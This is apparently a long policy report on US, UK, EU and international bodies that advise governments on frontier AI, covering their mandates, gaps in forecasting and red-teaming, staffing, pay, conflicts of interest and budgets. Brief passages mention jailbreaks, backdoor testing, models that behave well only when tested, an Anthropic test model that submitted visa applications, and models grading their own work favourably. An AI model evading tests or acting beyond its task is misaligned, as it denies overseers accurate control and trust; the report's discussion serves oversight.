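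Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the AI task force. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (Associated Press, 2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and includes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael's post also gives him a seat on the Pentagon committee. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as members.

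The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to decide what the federal government is responsible for. The 120 days began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is due around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's.

At that meeting the task force also asked PCAST, the president's science council, to report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The request at least puts loss of control over AI on the official agenda. But most of PCAST's members are technology executives and its only university scientist is a physicist, so it will probably need outside help with biosecurity.

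*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the rest of the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

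The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but its members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. The task force can still act through its members' own agencies. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, so Ferguson might act against a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one.

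### CAISI

CAISI has far more technical skill than either of these groups but much less standing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though a bill in the House would rename it again.

CAISI's mandate comes from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan, not from a law. It tests American models for national security risks, compares them with foreign ones, looks for hidden weaknesses such as backdoors, writes voluntary guidance and represents the United States in discussions of technical standards. Mahmood lists 15 tasks from the AI Action Plan and six from the commerce secretary, some of them overlapping. CAISI has 20 to 30 employees, so it has almost as many tasks as people.

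Funding is just as limited. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, would fill in. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. It published an evaluation of a Chinese model in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped appearing.

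### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The State Department's bureau treats AI as a tool hostile governments might use. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the bureau in 2025, and it formally opened in March 2026. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups as the bureau's main concerns.

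Computer Weekly reports that Anny Vu, a career diplomat, leads the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats under Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security. Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) lists the bureau's five offices, which cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space and threat assessment. The bureau must therefore divide its attention between AI and other subjects.

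The bureau's powers are diplomatic. It can raise a threat with allies, propose an agreement or help coordinate a response, but it can't inspect an American company's model. It has no statutory basis. Little is known about its size, but a predecessor planned in 2021 asked for 80 staff and $20.8 million, and Mahmood estimates that the present bureau is smaller. It has close ties to the State Department's own intelligence analysts, who know a great deal about the countries it follows, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge its forecasts.

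### Britain's two offices

UK AISI grew out of a task force the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It is part of the technology ministry and tests whether models can help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether their safeguards are weak, and whether they show signs that people could lose control of them. Like CAISI, it relies on agreements with companies and can't block a release. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's. Some of that pays for grants and computing, so the difference in the number of testers is smaller.

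UK AISI publishes more than CAISI does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 models and estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling about every eight months. That trend is close to a forecast, and others could score it if the institute attached a date and a probability. UK AISI also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so other governments can repeat its work.

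The Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, published five AI scenarios in 2026. It had based its five 2023 scenarios on different answers to questions such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it. One described highly capable but unpredictable models that anyone could download, and another was called "AI Disappoints".

Scenarios are useful for finding plans that work in only one future. An official who wants to retrain office workers as programmers can check how that plan would fare in each of the five scenarios. If it fails in four, it needs changing, whichever scenario is most likely. But a reader who sees five stories of similar length may assume that each has about a 20 percent chance. The office could prevent this by listing a few early signs of each scenario and the probability that they will appear by a certain date.

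### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI companies. The panel has a stronger formal role than any of the American or British advisers because it can issue a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or when it thinks a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules even though the Commission hasn't classified it that way. The alert has to include the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or hire experts to test it, and finally order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The panel can also ask the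 Commission to demand information from a company, which helps when a suspicion depends on data that only the company has.

However, the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. Its power to enforce these rules began only in August 2026, so it has little record to judge. The panel also concentrates on particular models, so an alert would be poorly suited to pointing out a mistaken belief behind the Commission's whole approach to AI.

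### Two international reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 experts who contribute to it, and about 30 governments and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI was changing so fast that the team also issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The report makes no policy recommendations and describes disagreements among experts instead of settling them, much as the Office of Technology Assessment did for Congress.

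The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence, which must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The panel's main advantage is that it gives a say to countries with no AI institute of their own. Its reports will probably overlap heavily with the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and neither group can make a company hand over data.

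### Which jobs nobody has

The table shows how fully each body does the four jobs of a technology council. It has no column for model testing because CAISI and UK AISI clearly do it.

| Body | Forecasting | Comparison with rivals | Challenge to official views | Steering research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Required, but without probabilities | Required | No | Pentagon needs only |
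| Super Intelligence Force | One report on risks and opportunities | Not a stated task | No | No |
| CAISI | No regular forecasts | Tests of Chinese models | Checks companies, not ministers | Helps other agencies |
| Bureau of Emerging Threats | Anticipates foreign threats | Adversaries' uses of AI | No | No |
| UK AISI | Measures trends | Some tests of foreign models | Checks companies, not ministers | Awards its own grants |
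| UK Government Office for Science | Scenarios | No | Red-teams emergency planning | Advises ministers |
| EU scientific panel | No | No | Alerts about particular models | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* and UN panel | Review other people's forecasts | No | No | No |

Government bodies focus most on comparing the United States with its rivals, but much of that work covers models and weapons. None has a clear duty to compare how quickly American and Chinese factories adopt AI, which may matter more by 2031.

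No body in the table has to publish forecasts with dates and probabilities and then score them. The Pentagon committee comes closest because the law requires it to look ahead "across multiple time horizons". It could easily fill the gap by putting 20 forecasting questions in its January report. One question could be whether, by the end of September 2027, the best Chinese model will be less than three months behind the best American one on CAISI's scale. Unless CAISI resumes publishing, nobody outside government will be able to check the answer. The committee itself could score only the questions resolved before the end of 2027, so another office should take over the longer ones.

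Challenges to official views are even rarer. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly on AI is more dangerous than using systems that don't fully behave as intended. That may be true of software that orders spare parts but not of software that picks targets. A red team should examine a claim this broad, important and disputed, but Hegseth's deputy co-chairs the committee best placed to do so.

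The Super Intelligence Force assumes that companies will tell the government about dangerous behaviour in time. The sample brief on disclosure in the section on red teams could go to Clayton with few changes. He may have people who could improve it, since a 2004 law requires the director of national intelligence to have analysts' conclusions red-teamed. That law covers intelligence reports but not White House policy, so Clayton would have to choose to extend the practice. He has less help with forecasting, because his predecessor closed the Strategic Futures Group.

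Britain has made the most progress on challenging its own plans, but the red team at the Government Office for Science works on emergency planning in general. An emergency plan for AI could be otherwise sound but wrong about how fast the technology is moving.

### Competing proposals

Mahmood's plan for the America First Policy Institute would make CAISI the government's "frontier analysis unit", in addition to its work on testing and standards and its role as a contact point for industry. The analysts would receive confidential reports from companies about where AI is heading, track its adoption around the world and help intelligence agencies decide what to collect about foreign projects. They would also write the quarterly report described earlier. CAISI as a whole would get $50 million to $100 million a year.

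This is probably the quickest way to get regular forecasts, because CAISI already employs people who understand the models. But companies would choose what to report, and Mahmood doesn't ask the analysts to give probabilities or track how accurate their forecasts are. Congress could add both requirements with one sentence of legislation.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, is aimed more at emergencies. It would enlarge CAISI into a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff. The director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior security officials. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

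Much of the initial cost is for a computing site secure enough to keep out foreign intelligence services. With such a site, the centre could keep a company's model on its own computers and examine the model's internal workings, which is one of the better ways to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. The proposal cites an estimate that the site would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one large model in 2024.

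The direct line to the president is harder to judge. It would remove most of the steps at which a warning can get lost, but a president called to several emergency meetings over false alarms might refuse the next one. The Government Accountability Office would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine its science. No other proposal in this debate includes as much outside scrutiny. The plan dates from 2025 and aimed for full capacity by early 2027, which is no longer realistic.

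A second Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development center for AI. The laboratory would develop better tests, study security weaknesses and advise on export controls. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the existing Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers took about 18 months to set up, so this one would be more useful for long-term research than for the next few model releases.

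In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a later bill.

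Three proposals would go beyond advice. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None had become law by 4 December.

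A regulator could demand the evidence that CAISI has to ask for. But its staff would have a reason to defend their own decisions. An official who approved a model in March would be reluctant to forecast in June that it will cause a disaster. If Congress passes one of these bills, the forecasters and the red team should work in a separate office with the right to see the regulator's data. Mahmood's unit could do the forecasting and red-teaming if Congress kept it separate from the people who approve models.

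### Too many bodies?

New bodies are often criticized for duplicating old ones. A former cyber diplomat made this criticism of the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats when it opened, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.’s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure* (2026). The department already had a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy, which Congress had put into law in 2022, and it restructured that bureau to make room for the new one.

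Incident reporting could become even more confusing. A developer that finds a serious breach may have to tell California, the European Commission and Michael's new system, each with its own form and deadline. The House science committee has also approved a voluntary federal programme to track flaws in AI. During an emergency, filing four reports could take the company's engineers away from fixing the problem. One shared form would solve most of this, although governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident.

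Duplication is more useful in testing, provided the testers don't copy each other. Suppose CAISI and the National Security Agency each miss a fifth of dangerous capabilities. If they use different methods and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one capability in 25, compared with one in five if they use the same test.

### Influence from companies

PCAST is due to write about AI risk, but its members include the heads of Nvidia, Meta and AMD, who would lose money if the government slowed AI down. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Mahmood wants CAISI to be a "front door" where companies can ask for help, including with deregulation, so the same staff might test a company's model and help it lobby another agency.

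One fair reply is that companies know things about their models that nobody else does. Another is that industry bodies can work. American stockbrokers have one that writes rules, inspects firms and expels offenders. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, has to approve that body's rules and can punish it for failing to enforce them. No federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers, so an industry body for AI would have to oversee itself.

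The EU keeps anyone with ties to AI companies off its panel, which protects the panel's independence but excludes many of the people who have built frontier models. The Office of Technology Assessment handled this better by letting interested parties criticise drafts while its own staff wrote the conclusions. PCAST could follow that example by having independent scientists draft the sections on risk and publishing the executives' comments separately.

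### Control by politicians

The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The critics it quotes fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

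Both sides have a point, because an independent office isn't much use if it is tiny and nobody listens to it. But there is no public sign yet of the extra money, and the reports have already stopped. The two events may be unrelated, since CAISI has lost staff as well as directors, and some of its work may have become secret.

Mahmood also worries about political control, but he fears that a future administration would divert CAISI into work on diversity and discrimination, and he wants Congress to forbid such work. A ban would protect CAISI's time, but it would also let politicians decide which questions its staff may ask. Testers might then hesitate to report that a model gives worse medical advice to women than to men, even though that is a technical fault. A law that listed CAISI's duties without listing forbidden subjects would be safer.

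Congress could also require CAISI to publish the unclassified results of each evaluation within 60 days, regardless of whom it reports to. Staff could still brief the White House first, as often as the president likes. Officials who wanted to withhold a result would have to classify it and tell the intelligence committees why.

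## Who should work there and on what terms

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, whose job is to help the armed forces use AI safely, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a GAO audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, and that the staff shortage had held back further work.

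A 2023 memo had authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, reports that the division's parent office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during a reorganisation, so higher salaries alone wouldn't have filled the seven empty posts. A working council where the armed services were meant to resolve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the division's staff were busy with other work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the head of the parent office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and has since reported to the under secretary for research.

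### What each person does

An AI council needs several kinds of specialist, and most of them spend little of the week writing reports.

| Role | A typical week |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Gets a new model running, checks that the test software isn't holding it back, reads a sample of its answers and repeats any surprising result |
| Forecaster | Writes two or three new questions, updates old forecasts, looks up base rates and scores whatever has resolved |
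| Analyst of rivals | Reads Chinese companies' papers, price lists and purchasing notices in the original, and revises one part of a longer comparison |
| Red-team member | Interviews the officials behind one assumption, builds the best case against it and tries the draft on a specialist |
| Biologist or cyber specialist | Judges whether a model's instructions would work in a real laboratory or network, and designs trials with novices |
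| Labour economist | Compares payroll data for exposed and similar occupations, and tries to separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates |
| Editor | Cuts a 30-page study to two pages, replaces vague words with probabilities, briefs the minister's office and records its replies |

The editor's post is the easiest to cut and perhaps the most dangerous to lose, because one vague phrase can undo months of analysis. Engineers need to work closely with subject specialists. A recent list of eight vacancies at Britain's AI Security Institute included a senior software engineer for its chemical and biological team and an engineering lead for its work on how AI influences people. At least four of the eight were open invitations to express interest, which let the institute talk to good candidates before it had a particular job to offer.

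The best-supported way to choose forecasters is by their track records. In the IARPA tournament, about 70 percent of the superforecasters, roughly the top 2 percent of participants, kept that rank the following year. If they had only been lucky, nearly all of them would have fallen out of the top group. The organisers had put them in strong teams by then, which also helped, but this can't explain how they reached the top the year before.

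Telling two good candidates apart takes many forecasting questions. Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.03 better than another's, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The real difference will be twice the random error only after about 180 questions, because (2 × 0.2 / 0.03)² is 178. No interview can provide that much evidence, so a council should recruit people who already have long public records and compare them on questions they all answered. A record built on elections is only partial evidence of skill with AI, where the superforecasters' caution has hurt their accuracy. A one-year trial contract with at least half the questions on AI would be a fairer test.

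The evidence for mixing disciplines is weaker. A 2013 study of 17.9 million scientific papers by Brian Uzzi and colleagues found that papers that drew mostly on familiar combinations of earlier work, with a few unusual ones, were about twice as likely as average to be highly cited. But citations don't measure forecasting accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists argued for months about the danger from AI and hardly changed each other's minds. People from different fields can also make the same mistake, as superforecasters and biologists did when they underestimated how much AI would help novices.

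The better reason to mix disciplines is that some questions need several kinds of knowledge. An engineer can show that a model answers 90 percent of a set of virology questions correctly, but may not know, as a biologist would, whether the questions cover the step where amateurs usually fail. The council should ask both for a written estimate before they talk to each other, to find out where they disagree.

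### Why posts stay empty

In 2025 the maximum salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200. The maximum on the scale for senior posts, most of which need Senate confirmation, was $250,600. Mahmood puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that new PhDs often join AI companies on twice the ordinary federal maximum (about $390,000) and that senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum (nearly $1 million).

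These comparisons slightly overstate the problem. Much of a company's pay comes as shares, which can lose value, and some researchers will accept less money for more freedom. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite far lower salaries, because companies restrict what they can study and publish. A government office could attract the same people by letting them publish. It would lose that advantage if its reports stopped appearing, as CAISI's have.

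Hiring is also slow. An ordinary federal appointment takes about 100 days, and in late 2024 a top-secret clearance took about eight months. Agencies can skip most of the usual ranking rules for technical AI jobs until 2028, but Mahmood points out that this helps more with choosing among candidates than with finding them.

Hiring delays leave more posts empty when people don't stay long. Suppose each engineer stays for two years and the council needs 11 months to hire and clear a successor. Each post is empty for 11 months out of every 35, so a council with 12 engineering posts will usually have about four vacancies. If new engineers can start on unclassified work after 100 days, there will usually be one or two vacancies. When a contract has a fixed end date, the council can advertise the job a year early and avoid most of the gap.

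Rules on shares deter some of the best candidates. An engineer who leaves an AI company usually gives up any shares that haven't yet vested, and may have to sell the rest to work on AI in government. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell. US tax law lets full-time officials postpone capital gains tax on a required sale if they move the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

Candidates also risk losing the new job. About a quarter of the federal government's AI-specific job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Many of the people who took those jobs were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025, which made them much easier to fire. Engineers who need a steady salary will remember those dismissals longer than any recruitment campaign. A council could reassure them with contracts that pay six months' salary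 if the government abolishes the post, which would also make closing the office a little more expensive.

Some departments don't know which AI workers they need. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI workers or the posts that required AI skills. The department therefore couldn't tell how many more people it needed, a problem that pay reform wouldn't have solved.

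### Ways around the obstacles

Governments already have several ways to hire people whom the normal system would miss.

| Route | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses | Up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the US personnel office | Total pay still can't exceed $250,600 |
| Special pay for critical posts | Pay above that ceiling | Needs special approval |
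| Secondment from a university, non-profit or FFRDC | The two employers can share the cost | The standard scheme excludes company engineers |
| Part-time service | Specialists keep their private jobs and work up to 130 days a year | They also keep their private interests |
| US Tech Force | Technical staff for one or two years, recruited centrally | They leave soon after learning how the office works |
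| Work through an FFRDC | More freedom over pay and hiring | A new centre takes more than a year to set up |
| UK AISI's allowance | A large technical supplement to civil service pay | Companies still pay much more |

Bonuses are the simplest first step. A 25 percent bonus would bring a $184,000 salary to $230,000, which is less than half the industry median but well above the ordinary pay ceiling. Mahmood also wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon can already do for some specialists. Twenty such posts would be plenty for a council of 40.

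The Tech Force, which the US personnel office announced in December 2025, is meant to place cohorts of 1,000 fellows across most large agencies, in teams of 30 to 40. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many of them could test a frontier model. Agencies pay the fellows, and Mahmood proposes a $50 million fund to cover a third of their salaries. For 1,000 fellows, that implies an average salary of about $150,000, which should attract good young programmers but few senior researchers.

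Part-time service is limited to 130 days, half of a working year. That is enough for a hospital's head of security to help design a cyber exercise or for a retired general to join a red team. This arrangement suits model testing less well, because a test may need daily attention for a month and a part-time engineer's other employer may be the company that built the model. The Pentagon can also borrow full-time staff from companies through a separate exchange programme, which Mahmood would extend to AI jobs across the government.

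UK AISI has probably found the most practical compromise, which is to add an allowance to the salary. Its 2025 job advertisements offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, with the allowance making up about half of the total at the top of that range. This is generous by British public-sector standards. The Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research institute, offered £96,000 to £115,000 in its October 2026 advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. A senior manager promoting AI across government could earn more than either, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). An allowance is easier to defend than a new pay scale, because the government can limit it to scarce skills and withdraw it when those skills are no longer scarce.

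### Who may test a former employer's model

In 2024 UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as research director. A council needs people who have worked at AI companies because they know how the companies build models and where the companies' tests are weak. But they may also own shares in a former employer, have friends there or hope to go back.

US law covers the most obvious conflicts of interest. Federal officials commit a crime if they take part in a particular matter that would affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are discussing a job. Small holdings are exempt, such as up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter. Under separate ethics rules, officials should generally stay out of matters involving an employer they left in the past year if a reasonable person would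 doubt their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission.

A one-year recusal period is rather short for AI. An engineer who helped design a company's safeguards in 2025 might still end up testing their own work in 2027, so a council could extend the period to two years. It also has to consider conflicts of interest involving rival companies. A tester who owns OpenAI shares could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic as easily as from a favorable one on OpenAI, so staying out of OpenAI's tests wouldn't remove the conflict.

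Selling the shares therefore makes recusal, or staying out of a case because of a conflict of interest, much easier to manage. Suppose nine of a council's 12 engineers came from three AI companies, three from each. If they sold their shares and had to avoid only their former employers, nine engineers could work on a test of any one of those companies. If they kept their shares and had to avoid all three companies, only three could. A large holding in Nvidia would cause a similar problem, because the company sells chips to most of the developers the council tests.

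A recused engineer can still help write tests that apply to every model, without using a former employer's secrets, and answer written questions that go on file. They shouldn't run the tests on their old company's model, grade the results or edit the conclusions. The director will sometimes want an exception because only one person understands a new technique. An ethics officer outside the testing team should decide whether to allow it, and the report should mention any exception.

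Secondees and part-time staff have stronger conflicts of interest, since another employer may still be paying them. A university biologist can usually test a model without a serious conflict if the university has no large contract with the model's developer. An engineer on loan from an AI company shouldn't test any company's model or see a rival's confidential data, but could still improve the council's software or join a red team on a subject such as hospital computers.

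There is little evidence on what officials do after they leave. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 former chief AI officers, who had led AI work at federal agencies, and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This is some evidence against the fear that public servants use such jobs to break into the AI industry. But FedScoop reported that many chief AI officers under President Biden also held another post, usually in technology or data. They were running their agencies' systems, so a specialist in testing frontier models might get very different job offers.

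Government service can also reinforce an existing career at a company that sells to the government. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports that Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was returning to the software company. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), written for the campaign group Revolving Door Project, lists members of the previous administration who moved to the AI industry. Such lists help reporters find conflicts of interest, but they can't show what share of officials moved to the industry or whether any of them did a company a favour first.

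American cooling-off rules mainly restrict what former officials say to the government. These officials may never represent a company to the government in a specific case they personally worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. But a tester could grade a company's model in May and start work there in July, provided they withdrew from the case as soon as they began discussing the job. A council could write a six-month paid wait into the contracts of people who sign off tests. For someone earning $230,000, that would cost $115,000. If two people a year left for companies they had tested, the total would be about 1 percent of the larger budget below.

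The council should publish what readers need to know without making junior staff targets for foreign spies or angry shareholders. Each test report could name the official who approved it, state how many of the other testers had worked for the developer and describe what they were allowed to do. Senior staff should publish their past employers, shareholdings and outside income. The council should also disclose any free computing or money it receives from companies.

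### An office of 40 and an office of 12

The larger office could do all four jobs of a technology council and run its own tests. The smaller one is for a country that already has a testing body, as the United States and Britain do. The salaries are illustrative averages for Washington, including bonuses.

| Role | Office of 40 | Office of 12 | Average pay | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and deputy | 2 | 1 | $240,000 | Fixed five-year term |
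| Machine-learning engineers | 12 | 2 | $230,000 | Two to four years |
| Forecasters | 5 | 3 | $170,000 | One-year trial, then three-year contracts |
| Analysts of rivals | 5 | 2 | $170,000 | Permanent |
| Red team | 4 | 2 | $190,000 | Two years, then a different job |
| Biology (2), cyber (2), labour markets (1) | 5 | Part-time only | $200,000 | Three years or secondment |
| Editors | 3 | 1 | $160,000 | Permanent |
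| Computing, security, ethics and administration | 4 | 1 | $160,000 | Permanent |

Red-team members serve short terms so that they don't grow too close to the officials they challenge. Analysts who study rivals need long terms, because knowledge of Chinese companies and ministries takes years to build. Forecasters' contracts should depend partly on their scores, but a manager should also check that they haven't been avoiding hard questions.

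| Annual cost, $ million | Office of 40 | Office of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Benefits and offices, at half of pay | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Computing | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Outside studies, trials and part-time staff | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Secure rooms, clearances and travel | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **23.7** | **5.4** |

The larger total is more than twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, but similar to the cost of the smaller AI laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposed. The federation also notes that testers can work on models that companies have already trained. Computing for this work costs millions of dollars a year, whereas building an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions.

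The $6 million for computing has three parts. Renting 64 advanced chips all year, at an assumed $4 an hour each, would cost about $2.2 million and let the office run downloadable models privately. Another $2 million would pay for 2,000 test attempts on each of 20 other models, at $50 an attempt. The remaining $1.8 million is for unplanned work, such as repeating a suspicious test or retraining a copy of a model to find out whether it has an ability that it didn't show in testing. Prices change quickly, so the office should set this budget as a number of tests and recalculate the cost every year.

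Paying each of the 12 engineers $500,000 would add about $3.2 million, or roughly a seventh of the total, so a government could afford to match the industry median for a small group. Persuading legislators to pay a tester twice as much as a cabinet secretary would be harder.

The office of 12 has to drop its own tests of frontier models. It would keep two engineers to examine other people's tests, repeat a few and explain to the forecasters what a score means. It would also replace its own specialists with six part-timers, each working about 30 days a year. At $900 a day, they would cost $162,000 a year. The red team could manage only three or four briefs a year, and should use them to test the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong. If it spread itself more widely, it would be as overstretched as Israel's two devil's advocates.

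It would be a mistake for the US or UK government to keep the testers and drop the forecasters, because scored forecasts are much scarcer there than model tests. A country with no testing body might reasonably make that choice, but it would probably get more for its money by sharing an institute with its neighbours than by hiring five engineers of its own.

### Which work AI agents could take over

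AI agents could do much of the routine work in both offices, such as translating Chinese papers, watching for changes in companies' prices, running standard tests overnight and flagging transcripts that look odd. They could also write first drafts of almost everything. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the time savings are tempting. Michael's figure covers only drafting, but even if an expert then spent 40 hours checking the draft, the report would take less than a quarter of the old time. An unchecked draft might contain a confidently stated mistake that nobody in the office had noticed.

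The best AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on short-range questions, so a council shouldn't pay five people to update hundreds of short-range probabilities by hand. Its forecasters would spend more of their time deciding which questions matter, writing definitions that an outsider can apply, and finding sources that the AI agents have all relied on without checking. A good Brier score doesn't prove that someone can do these things, so the hiring test should include writing ten questions about a minister's plan. The forecasters would also make the ten-year forecasts, for which neither people nor machines have a good record.

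AI agents also need conflict-of-interest rules. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above that of other models or people, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. A council shouldn't rely on a company's model alone to grade that company's newest product. It could use models from two or three developers and have an engineer grade a random sample by hand. If developers object to a rival's model processing their confidential results, the council would need to run a downloadable model on its own computers.

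Classified work limits what the agents can do. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps, in a reply to GAO, complained that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems. If a council has the same problem with its agents, its people will do the most sensitive work with the least help from AI, so it shouldn't cut staff on the assumption that the agents will cover everything.

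A named person should always be responsible for certain judgments. An AI agent might calculate that a model has crossed a cyber tripwire, but the head of the cyber agency should confirm it, because hospitals may have to shut down their computers. The same goes for telling a minister that a company has probably hidden something, deciding whether to trust a whistleblower, or allowing an engineer to test a former employer's model. In each case, someone may later have to explain to a legislature what they knew and why they acted. An official who can only answer that the software recommended it hasn't done the job, and the council should rehearse these explanations to catch the problem beforehand.
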